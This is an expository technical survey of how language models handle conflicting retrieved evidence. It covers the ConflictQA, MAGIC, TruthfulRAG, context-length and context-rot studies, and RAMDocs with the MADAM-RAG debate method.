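Zhao and colleagues started from two existing sets of questions whose answers lie in a knowledge graph. Three people checked that the triples for each question supported the answer, and the researchers took matching text from introductory paragraphs on Wikipedia. GPT-4o then generated a plausible wrong answer to each question. The researchers swapped this answer into the triples to make a false graph, and had GPT-4o write an encyclopedia-style passage around the altered triples to make a false text. In the simpler half of the test, which has 802 questions, one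 source is entirely right and the other is wrong, and either alone is enough to produce an answer. The researchers warn the model in the prompt that the triples and texts may conflict.

The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the twelve tested models answered exactly right.

| Model | Both sources correct | False triples, correct text | Correct triples, false text |
|---|---|---|---|
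| GPT-5.1 | 87.3 | 32.1 | 51.9 |
| o3-mini | 86.9 | 38.0 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 32.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 7.6 | 52.4 |

False triples reduced all twelve models' performance more than false text did. A typical question came with two short triples and nearly 400 tokens of prose, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that models rely on triples because triples are concise and explicit. If so, when a program copies a wrong fact from a document into a graph, the fact does more damage there than in the document.

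The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they were because it counts an answer that names both candidates as wrong, although reporting both may be sensible when two sources disagree. Zhao and colleagues also publish a score that gives such answers partial credit. If every question had a single correct answer, the two scores would imply that GPT-5.1 named both candidates a little under a quarter of the time, whichever source was false. It would have given only a wrong answer on about 46% of questions with false triples and 23% with false text. These estimates are rough because some questions have several correct answers, but the model still showed a preference for triples.

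It doesn't carry over well to the harder half of the test, 430 questions that need facts from both sources. For example, a model may have to say where the film that won the 2018 Golden Lion was shot when only the graph records the award. On these questions, false text reduced exact answers by a larger proportion than false triples did for eight of the twelve models, including GPT-4o and all three that Zhao and colleagues class as reasoning models. GPT-5.1 still lost slightly more from false triples. Designers can't assume that models will always follow the graph over the text.

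### How the prompt changes the winner

Zhao and colleagues then asked the models to reason step by step before answering. This helped eleven of the twelve models when the triples were false. When the text was false, it helped the stronger models but made weaker ones, such as Qwen3-8B, worse. In their written reasoning, the models often justified trusting the text by saying it was detailed.

One question was where the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" had died. The triple correctly gave Richard Nixon's place of death as New York City, while a false passage about Los Angeles listed him among notable people who had died there. GPT-4o named both cities when asked directly. When asked to reason step by step, it answered Los Angeles because it judged the passage more reliable for giving more context. The passage was long because GPT-4o had written it that way, so its length was not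 evidence of where Nixon died.

The order of the evidence mattered to some models. When the triples were false, putting them before rather than after the text changed GPT-4o's share of exact answers by about 10 points and o3-mini's by less than one point.

Zhao and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy called XoT. The model first lists every answer that the evidence could support and briefly explains each one. It then compares the explanations and chooses an answer. On the Nixon question, the model chose New York City. On the simpler questions, XoT raised GPT-4o's share of exact answers from 32.7% to 43.1% when the evidence included false triples, but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the evidence included false text.

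A user doesn't know in advance which source is wrong, so the fair measure is the average over both cases. On the simpler questions, XoT raised that average by about 3 points for GPT-4o, left it roughly unchanged for GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and lowered it for the other three models in the detailed results, including by about 13 points for Qwen3-8B. Much of the apparent improvement with false triples therefore comes from models relying more on one source and less on the other. On the harder questions, GPT-4o improved in both cases, so the method may be worth trying with a capable model.

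Any prompt can help only so much here, because ConflictQA's triples carry no date or source and the false passages imitate the style of the true ones. Often the model's only basis for choosing an answer is what it learned in training, such as that Nixon died in New York City. A high score would show that the model had learned the relevant facts and used them, but the same model would be guessing on a question about an obscure person.

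### Noticing that two passages disagree

ConflictQA tells the model that there may be a conflict, but in ordinary use the model has to detect conflicts without being told. In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) asked five models to find contradictions between paired passages generated from a knowledge graph. For each pair, they took a small piece of a graph drawn from Wikidata, had a language model alter it, and turned the original and altered versions into prose. The resulting 1,080 pairs each contain one to four conflicts.

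Some conflicts are direct, as when one passage gives 1962 and the other 1971. Others take several steps of reasoning to detect. One passage might place Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins, while the other says that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. No sentence in the second passage directly contradicts the first, so a reader has to know that a town can't be in two states to see the conflict.

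On average the models detected 64.5% of the conflicting pairs and pointed to every conflict in only 40.5%. A model failed on a pair if it missed the conflict in any of three attempts. GPT-4o-mini came first, with 83.6% and 55.0%, ahead of OpenAI's much more expensive reasoning model o1. But every pair in the test contains a conflict, so a model that always reported one would detect 100%. GPT-4o-mini may have reported conflicts more readily, so how often a model pointed to every conflict is more informative than how often it detected one. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones would very likely do better.

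Turning both passages into triples can make a conflict easier to see. A simple program can find two triples that start from the Harbour Museum, share the relation "opened in" and end in different years. But it must be told which relations allow only one value. Two "founded by" triples with different names may both be true, since a museum can have two founders. The program will also miss the conflict about Novo Jardim unless someone has given it the rule about towns and states.

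### TruthfulRAG step by step

A graph can also contradict the model's memory. *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a master's thesis by Dell'Oro, replaced the correct answers in a graph with false but readable ones. GPT-4.1 followed the altered graph on 57 to 62% of questions when one method chose which paths to show the model, and on 40 to 42% when another method did. The sample was only 86 questions, but it suggests that how often a model follows a graph depends partly on the method used to select facts from it.

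*TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2025) describes a three-step process intended to make models follow the evidence in such cases.

The system retrieves text as usual and splits it into segments. The same language model that will answer the question turns each segment into triples, which together form a small graph for that question alone.

**Retrieve paths.** The system picks out the entities and relations that matter to the question and finds the ten closest matches for each in the graph. From every matching entity it follows edges for up to two hops. It then scores each path p by how many of the matches lie on it:

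Ref(p) = α · (share of key entities on p) + β · (share of key relations on p)

The weights α and β set the balance between the two. The ten best paths are passed to the next step, along with descriptions of their entities and relations.

**Filter by the change in entropy.** Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. It is zero when the model is certain, one bit when it is split evenly between two options and two bits when it is split evenly among four. For an answer of L tokens, the system averages over the positions t and the likeliest candidates i at each position:

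H = −(1/L) Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢ(t) · log₂ pᵢ(t)

The model answers once without evidence and once with each path, and the system calculates the difference:

ΔH = H(with the path) − H(without evidence)

If ΔH is above a threshold, usually one bit, the system keeps the path and treats it as a challenge to the model's memory. It drops the other paths, and the model writes its final answer from the remaining ones.

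Suppose the model assigns nearly all its probability to 1962 as the year the Harbour Museum opened, so its entropy is near zero. When given a path that gives 1971, it spreads its probability evenly over four years. Its entropy rises to two bits, and the path passes.

The filter can miss a complete change of answer. If the path leads the model to switch to 1971 with full confidence, entropy stays near zero, just as it would if the model had no reason to switch.

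### Does it find the truth?

Liu and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four sets. FaithfulRAG is an earlier method that compares the retrieved text with a written statement of what the model learned in training.

| Model | No retrieval | Text retrieval | FaithfulRAG | TruthfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.6 | 68.6 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
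| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.9 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2 | 62.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |

TruthfulRAG beat plain retrieval by 10 to 19 points, but it beat FaithfulRAG by only 0.2 to 2.3. It also did slightly better than plain retrieval when the passages contained no conflict. It took 35 to 62 seconds per question, compared with less than three for plain retrieval, because the model has to extract a new graph and try each path every time.

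Liu and colleagues also removed one part at a time, using GPT-4o-mini. The graph without the filter averaged 77.4%, and the filter applied to ordinary text averaged 76.4%. Either part alone gives most of the improvement, so someone who finds a minute per question too long could reasonably try just one.

These tests can't show all that the system's name implies. Three of the four question sets include passages that contradict well-known facts, and the "correct" answer is whatever the passage says, which helps explain the very low scores without retrieval. In the paper's worked example, a passage places the city of Nuevo Laredo in the Mexican state of Sinaloa, when it is actually in Tamaulipas. The path to Sinaloa raises GPT-4o-mini's entropy, so the filter keeps it, and the model answers "Sinaloa". Liu and colleagues call this the accurate response, but the system has led the model to repeat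 a false statement despite good reason to doubt it.

TruthfulRAG makes answers faithful to the retrieved evidence, which is useful if that evidence is more reliable than the model's memory, as with a company's current price list. But entropy rises when a passage contradicts the model's memory, whether the passage is true or false, so the rise doesn't show which one is correct.

The filter doesn't reliably produce consistency between sources either. Suppose the search returns both the guidebook and the newspaper, and the model's stored answer is 1962. The guidebook's path agrees with that answer, so the filter drops it. The newspaper's path may raise the entropy enough to stay. If it does, the model receives only 1971, with no sign that the sources disagree. If the stored answer had been 1971, the same process would have favoured 1962. When passages disagree, the filter tends to keep whichever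 one contradicts the model, regardless of which is correct.

### Graphs that date their facts

A graph can handle facts that go out of date, such as Argentina's reign as football's world champions, by attaching a start date and an end date to each triple. When a program reads that Spain has won, it adds a triple for Spain starting in 2026 and puts an end date on the one for Argentina. It should keep the old triple, since someone may still ask who held the title in 2024.

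This works well for facts where a new value replaces the old one, such as officeholders, prices, addresses and the current version of a rule. The program again has to be told whether the relation allows only one value at a time. If it closes the old "employed by" triple whenever it finds a new employer, it will wrongly mark the first job as ended for anyone who has two.

Without upkeep, a graph may be worse than text for changing facts. Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which graph retrieval was 16.6% less accurate than text retrieval on questions that needed up-to-date knowledge. TruthfulRAG did raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, from 67.3% with plain retrieval to 85.0%. But the filter alone, working on ordinary text, reached 83.2%, so the graph added less than two points. Neither version compared dates. The gain came from getting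 the model to follow passages newer than its training.

Publication dates can't settle when the Harbour Museum opened, because the later publication may have copied a mistake or corrected one. A rule that always prefers the newest source would be right about the football but no better than a guess about the museum. It would be harmful with the planted news stories that NPR and NewsGuard used, because a false report of something that supposedly happened yesterday is newer than almost everything that contradicts it. If the program automatically retires the older, true triple, the model gets no sign of the disagreement. That would be a serious failure, because models readily followed false triples in the simpler half of ConflictQA.

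The program also has to record the right date. If an article published in 2026 mentions a museum director appointed in 2019, the start date should be 2019. If the program uses the publication date instead, the graph will show no director, or the wrong one, for those seven years. A system can at least trace such mistakes if it stores the date of the fact, the date of the source and the date it added the triple in separate fields.

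When dates can't settle a dispute, a designer can store claims instead of bare facts. In a claim graph, "the museum opened in 1962" is its own entry, linked to the guidebook that states it, the newspaper that contradicts it, and any document either of them cites. Wikidata already does part of this by letting editors keep several values for one property, attach references and dates to each, and mark one as preferred or deprecated.

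A claim graph takes more work to build and uses more of the context because each fact comes with its sources. But it can show that four websites giving 1962 all cite the same guidebook, or that the newspaper used the museum's founding charter. If the guidebook and the newspaper each relied on a record since lost, the graph can only show that they disagree, and the model should report both years.

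## Why adding more passages can lower accuracy

Storing every claim with its sources and retrieving more passages both make the input longer, and either can lower accuracy even when the input includes the right passage. Some researchers attribute the drop to the length itself, and others to passages that the model may use instead of the right one.

An early explanation was that accuracy depends on where the relevant passages appear. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that models make better use of material at the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) found a slight effect of the same kind with only five passages per question. The share of exact answers was 55.7% with the relevant passages at the end, 54.5% at the beginning and 53.9% in the middle. Irrelevant passages had a much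 larger effect. For questions that needed two passages, adding one misleading passage to the two right ones cut performance by more than 26%.

Position effects also depend on the model. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight two small models gave to each part of an input. Gemma-3-4B gave more weight to both ends when the input had 20 or 50 sentences, but at 100 sentences the pattern became a sharp step. Llama-3-8B had a smooth profile at all three lengths. Putting the best passage last is easy to try, but it may not help every model.

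### Longer input, same evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of input length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put all the information needed to solve a short problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short programs.

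The researchers also asked the models to recite each problem word for word, to check that they could still find it. When the exam questions were stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 out of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and then with masked tokens. Masking hides the filler from the model but keeps its positions, so the question is still 30,000 tokens away from the information. The table shows accuracy in percent with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

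| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, masked | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points when the information was right next to the question, with the blank spaces before both, so the distance between the information and the question can't be the whole explanation.

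Larger models lost less accuracy, though Du and colleagues tested them only with blank spaces. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points in school mathematics and about 3 or fewer on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost no more than 4 points on any task and gained 6 in school mathematics. The figures for Claude include a fall of 68 points on the exam questions, but they are identical for two tasks, which looks like a copying error.

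Du and colleagues propose having the model recite the relevant evidence, then answer from that recitation in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of distracting essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the evidence.

### Same length, different rivals

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt length almost constant and changed the content. Each prompt held 20 excerpts of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the excerpts that a word-matching search ranked highest among those without the answer. The easier version replaced 15 of those 19 with low-ranked excerpts from the same collection.

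Phi-2, a small open model, gave the exact answer 52.5% of the time when it saw only the right excerpt, 24.5% in the hard version and 30.5% in the easier one. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.5%, 22.0% and 26.5% in the same conditions. Switching from the hard version to the easier one recovered only 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost. Qwen's gain of 4.5 points could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the excerpts were 80 words long. Under a looser measure that counted the answer if it appeared anywhere in the output, both models clearly improved with the shorter excerpts, by 7 and 9 points.

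Weaker rivals helped, but most of the loss remained. Length didn't necessarily cause the rest, because four strong rivals were still in the prompt.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) found that competing sentences lowered accuracy much more than added length did. The model had to give the river's code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Liu surrounded that sentence with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or other sentences about secret codes. At lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 96% to 100% with neutral filler and 11% to 21% with the other codes.

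Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five tested models scored 97 to 100% when every other code belonged to something else, but 25 to 52% when at least one sentence contradicted the correct sentence.

A drop in accuracy is less surprising when the added passages contradict the correct one and nothing in the prompt shows which is right. If one sentence gives a river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7310, even a perfect reader would have to guess. Ghaffari and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma-3-4B, with 50 other sentences around the true code. Adding one sentence with the same wording but a different code cut accuracy from 100% to 67%. With two such sentences it was 33%, and with three it was 40%. Picking a code at random would score 50%, 33% and 25% in these three cases. With only 15 trials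 at each point, the model's results are hard to tell apart from guessing. When the added sentences labeled their codes differently, for example as a "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100%.

These two tests therefore mostly measure how the model handles contradictions it cannot resolve. They are relevant to an agent that retrieves both 1962 and 1971 for the museum, but less so to one that retrieves passages that merely look relevant.

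In another test by Ghaffari and colleagues, the question had a clear answer. The model had to find one character's castle among 300 records of about the same total length. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both scored 100% when the other records were about unrelated objects. When every record followed the same template but named a different character, Claude fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1 to 96.7%. Many of Claude's calls failed, leaving only 36 usable answers, of which four were wrong.

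### How rivals take attention

The usual explanation for competition is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it produces each word. It works roughly like this:

1. The model gives each earlier token a score, which is higher when the token matches what the current step calls for.
2. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which turns modest differences into large ones.
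3. It divides each result by the total, so that the weights add up to one.

If s is the score of the right passage and sⱼ are the scores of everything else, treating each passage as a single unit, the right passage gets

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + Σⱼ e^sⱼ)

Because the weights always add up to one, anything a rival gains comes from the rest of the input.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured these scores in the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that do most of the retrieval. The right passage scored about 7 to 10 above a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 above passages on the same subject. If the gaps are 8 and 2, the right passage gets 97% of the weight when the other 99 passages are filler. Replacing ten of those with same-subject passages cuts its share to 42%, and replacing all 99 cuts it to 7%, so the first ten replacements lower the share more than the other 89 do.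 Adding 900 more filler passages to the original 99 would only lower it to 75%.

Accuracy follows a similar curve. Gao and colleagues filled a 128,000-token prompt with different mixtures of repeated filler and related passages that didn't contain the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0% with no related passages, 72.5% when related passages made up a tenth of the mixture, and 62.0% when they made up all of it. A tenth is still around a hundred passages, so this doesn't mean that one stray passage ruins an answer.

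Across 126,473 trials, Liu found that attention on the right sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much probability the models lost on the correct answer, while length explained 2 to 8%. This is good evidence that attention is linked to the failure, but Liu did not change attention directly to test whether accuracy would change. Gao and colleagues sharpened attention by adjusting its formula so that high scores counted for more, and accuracy fell. They suggest the model had learned to work with the original formula, so this result doesn't rule out attention as the cause.

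### How far the results can be reconciled

Part of the disagreement comes from the filler. Models rarely see large amounts of blank space or masked text during training, so these fillers may not be as neutral as they seem. When Liu masked the filler in the secret-code test, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, but it did not fall when the same filler was left visible. On exam questions, the model scored 59.1% without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank spaces.

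So the masked and blank inputs probably overstate the effect of length. But when Du and colleagues used ordinary essays instead, Llama's score at adding numbers still fell by 59 points from 96%, mostly within the first 7,000 tokens. Essays may distract a model somewhat, but they contain little that it could confuse with the numbers it has to add.

The task probably matters more. The models in Liu's study only had to copy a code, while those in Du's had to calculate, reason or write a program. The table allows a comparison within one study, by Gao and colleagues. It gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent on Natural Questions, where one passage is enough, and on HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning.

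| Filler | Natural Questions, 4,000 tokens | Natural Questions, 128,000 tokens | HotpotQA, 4,000 tokens | HotpotQA, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated sentence | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 70.0 |
| Random Wikipedia passages | 88.5 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 49.0 |
| Passages on the same subject | 82.5 | 62.0 | 67.0 | 48.0 |

With the repeated sentence, 32 times as much text lowered accuracy by only 2 points on the simple questions but by 16.5 on the harder ones. Each figure rests on 200 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the gap between these two drops is much larger. Length seems to do little harm when a model can copy the answer from one place, and much more when it has to reason in several steps. Related passages lower accuracy on both kinds of question.

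Gao and colleagues also tested filtering a prompt already full of competing passages. They removed either related or random passages from a 131,000-token prompt. As the prompt shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by about the same amount either way. Removing related passages had a clear advantage only once almost none of them were left.

The attention formula alone doesn't easily explain this. Random passages should take little weight from the right one, so removing them should have helped less than it did. Shortening the input apparently helps in itself. A designer who can't keep out passages that compete with the right one may therefore still improve accuracy by removing whichever passages are easiest to remove.

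Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The larger models in these studies lost less accuracy, and they too are now old. The direction of the effects probably carries over to current models better than their magnitude does.

### When an agent's own history fills the context

In these tests, the researchers built each prompt in advance, whereas an agent builds its own as it works. After dozens of searches, most of the agent's context consists of old results and its own reasoning. Developers often call the resulting drop in accuracy "context rot".

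*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied context rot in four large open models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. The agents answered difficult search questions from three benchmarks, with up to 100 rounds per question and context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. A separate model classified each run by whether it ended with a confident answer, an uncertain answer, an admission of failure or no answer.

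The agents often gave up or offered a wrong answer with low confidence long before the context was full. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that take many web searches, 58% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53% of Qwen3.5's ended in one of these two ways. These endings were also common among the failed runs on questions that the same model usually got right, so they don't seem to be due only to hard questions, which naturally produce long, unsuccessful searches.

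Xia and colleagues then labelled each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning it had tried repeatedly without progress. Runs generally ended badly more often if they had more struggling steps than others of similar length, or if they were longer than others with a similar share of struggling steps. Both length and content seem to matter here too, although the researchers didn't control either directly.

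Telling the agents to keep searching barely helped, lowering GLM-4.7's rate of such endings on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%. Changing what was in the context worked better. The table shows BrowseComp results for four of the seven methods tested. Figures are percentages of runs, except for tool calls, which are counts of searches, page visits and similar actions.

| Method | Qwen3.5, correct | Qwen3.5, tool calls | Qwen3.5, gave up or doubtful and wrong | Qwen3.5, unfinished | GLM-4.7, correct |
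|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the context alone | 35.0 | 21.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| Summarise at a length limit | 46.6 | 57.7 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 49.0 |
| Discard old tool results at a limit | 44.6 | 40.8 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 46.0 |
| Keep the latest three rounds, trim and summarise the rest | 48.2 | 46.8 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 44.6 |
| Hand tasks to sub-agents | 54.0 | 57.4 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 44.0 |

A sub-agent searches in a separate context and returns only a summary, which keeps most of the text out of the main agent's input. This method worked best for Qwen3.5, and it was the best of the three tried on GLM-5.0. GLM-4.7, a weaker agent, did better across the three benchmarks with trimming and summaries.

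All the methods raised accuracy on BrowseComp, but the agents also made roughly two to three times as many tool calls, so part of the gain comes from searching for longer. Many agents that would have given up instead ran out of rounds. When Xia and colleagues had Qwen3.5 summarise at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, inconclusive endings fell from 20% to 2%, but unfinished runs rose from 16% to 38% and accuracy hardly changed.

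Another way to use the extra searches is to run the agent several times without context management. Taking the most common answer from eight runs gave Qwen3.5 a score of 52.7% on BrowseComp, which rose to 62.3% after excluding runs where the agent ended unsure or gave up. On the benchmark where fewer runs ended this way, repeated runs matched or beat the best context management for the same number of tool calls.

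A summary can drop one side of a disagreement between sources, as TruthfulRAG's filter can. Xia and colleagues measured accuracy on questions with a single answer, so their results don't show how often this happens.

### Choosing how many passages to retrieve

The simplest way to keep out competing passages is to retrieve fewer, but that can leave out the right one. Iratni and colleagues trained a classifier to predict how many passages each question needed. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four passages, an embedding-based search that always retrieved five gave 14.1% exact answers. When the researchers supplied the number each question needed and the search retrieved only that many, it gave 12.8%, because it often ranked a needed passage too low to be included.

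Retrieving a larger set and having a language model choose the best passages from it worked better, giving 15.3%. Removing competing passages helps only if the evidence is still among the passages selected.

A small invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a question needs one passage. The search ranks it first half the time, and each further passage halves the chance that it is still missing. With k passages, the chance that the right one is present is 1 − 0.5ᵏ. Suppose also that the model gets past each rival with probability q, independently of the others, which is a simplified version of the model that Ghaffari and colleagues use. Then

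accuracy = (1 − 0.5ᵏ) · qᵏ⁻¹

The table gives the results in percent for strong rivals (q = 0.9) and weak ones (q = 0.98).

| Passages retrieved | Right passage present | Accuracy, strong rivals | Accuracy, weak rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 70.9 | 84.0 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 68.3 | 88.2 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 63.6 | 89.4 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 38.7 | 83.3 |

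Accuracy peaks at three passages when the rival passages are strong and at five when they are weak. The estimated fall beyond that is probably too steep, since Gao and colleagues found that later rivals reduce accuracy less than early ones. Better ranking helps more than adjusting the number of passages. If the search put the right passage first 80% of the time, and each further passage cut the remaining chance of missing it by 80%, two passages would give 86% accuracy even with strong rivals.

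## The RAMDocs test: ambiguity, misinformation and noise in one set of documents

When a question is ambiguous, two passages can give different answers that are both correct, and filtering one out makes the response worse. Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, and the search returns four passages. The first gives 1963 for the basketball player. The second gives 1956 for Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning professor. The third is a falsified biography of the basketball player that gives 1998. The fourth covers the basketball player's college career and doesn't mention his birth.

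The years 1963 and 1956 are the birth years of two men with the same name, so a good answer gives both and explains which man each belongs to. It leaves out 1998, which is misinformation. The fourth passage is noise because it is on the subject but contains no birth year. A system therefore can't answer well by always choosing one year or by reporting every year it finds.

This example appears in the prompts for RAMDocs, a test released in April 2025. Earlier tests mostly dealt with ambiguity and misinformation separately. RAMDocs can combine both, along with noise, in the documents for a single question.

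### What the test contains

The 500 questions come from AmbigDocs, an older test built around names that several people, places or things share. On average, each question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents. Of those, 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 support a false one and 1.08 are noise. RAMDocs varies how many documents support each answer because real searches often return many pages about a famous person and only one about someone else with the same name.

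The questions have an average of 0.61 false documents each, so at least 39% of them have none. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from ambiguity. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one, so a model that finds two of three valid answers scores zero, the same as a model that finds none.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, got the best result without the developers' own method, scoring 32.60% with all the documents pasted into one prompt. It scored 5.80% without any documents, partly because models tend to give only one answer when asked about an ambiguous name.

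To test the effect of uneven support, the developers took 200 questions with two valid answers and used only accurate, relevant documents. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. Llama's score with a single prompt fell by up to 8% as the gap widened. The developers attribute this to the model increasingly favouring the better-documented answer and leaving out the other.

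False documents lowered the score much more. In another set of 200 questions, two valid answers had one document each, and the developers added one to three documents promoting the same false answer. The score with a single prompt fell by 46%. Three false documents outnumber the two true ones, so this test is harsher than most of RAMDocs.

### One reader for each document

MADAM-RAG, the method that the developers proposed alongside the test, has separate copies of a model read the documents. They call each copy an agent, although it doesn't search for anything. On the Michael Jordan question, the method would work like this:

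1. Each agent receives the question and one passage, and writes an answer with an explanation. The four answers are 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown".
2. Another copy of the model, the aggregator, reads the four responses without the passages. It writes a combined answer and explains it, ideally noticing that 1963 and 1956 belong to different people.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's answer and explanation, looks at its own passage again, and either keeps its answer or revises it.
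4. The aggregator combines the new responses. The process ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Having each agent read one document is meant to keep an answer from being lost because few documents support it. In a single prompt, a model may give little weight to one passage about the professor when several others are about the basketball player. Here an agent reads that passage alone, so 1956 at least reaches the aggregator. But the agent with the false biography will report 1998 just as confidently in the first round. The final answer then depends on whether the aggregator and the later rounds can remove it.

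The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly correct. In the version of FaithEval used here, each question has one right answer and some passages have been altered. Astute RAG is an earlier method in which the model generates relevant information from its training, sorts that information and the retrieved passages into groups whose contents agree, and answers from the most reliable group.

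| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Single prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Single prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Single prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
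| GPT-4o-mini | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG came first in every comparison, but the headline gains reported for Llama, 11.4 points on AmbigDocs and 15.8 on FaithEval, somewhat overstate its advantage. Each is measured against the weaker of the two alternatives, which was Astute RAG on AmbigDocs and the single prompt on FaithEval. Against the stronger alternative, the gains are 4.0 and 6.0 points. On RAMDocs itself, Llama improved by 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Qwen's improvement of 5.6 points is more convincing.

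The developers also used Llama to test which parts of the method matter. In the first round on RAMDocs, replacing a plain list of the agents' answers with the aggregator's response raised F1 from 59.8 to 68.6. F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of given answers that are right with the share of right answers given. Going from one round to three added 3.6 points without the aggregator. With it, the extra rounds raised the share of given answers that were right from 67.4% to 68.6%, but the model tended to find slightly fewer of the valid answers. On FaithEval, three rounds without the aggregator raised accuracy by 21.1 points. Debate seems to help agents abandon a false answer when a question has only one right answer, but it seems to make little difference when a question has several.

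### What the debate costs

With ten documents, three rounds take 30 agent calls and three aggregator calls, compared with one call for a single prompt. When Korn (2026) rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini in *Architecture Matters*, the median question took 337 seconds, compared with 6.4 for a single prompt, and cost about 2.3 cents, compared with 0.04. Korn ran the agents one after another, as the original code does, so running them in parallel would save most of the time but wouldn't reduce the cost.

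The rebuilt system also failed to answer 41.4% of ordinary questions for which nobody had planted a false document. It got 56.6% of them right, while a single prompt got about 92%. In Korn's version, the agents read each other's full responses between rounds instead of the summary in the published description, which may explain part of the failure. The documents may also play a part, since more than two-thirds of those in RAMDocs support a valid answer. An ordinary search for ten passages can return many that don't contain the answer, and then most of the agents have nothing to report.

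Debate among models has generally had a poor record. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared several debate methods with single models and found that debate used far more tokens and time for little gain.

An approach that needs less computation is to train one model to go through the documents in the same way. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on fewer than a thousand examples. Before answering, the model writes down whether each document supports an answer. It then names the pattern among the documents, such as outdated information, conflicting opinions or misinformation, and writes a response that fits that pattern.

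They scored refusals with F1, which reflects both how many of a model's refusals were justified and how many of the necessary refusals it made. On 736 new examples, untrained models scored at most 0.429 and trained ones at least 0.826. Shortening the instructions from 1,965 words to 40 hardly changed the trained models' scores, so their performance didn't depend on a long prompt.

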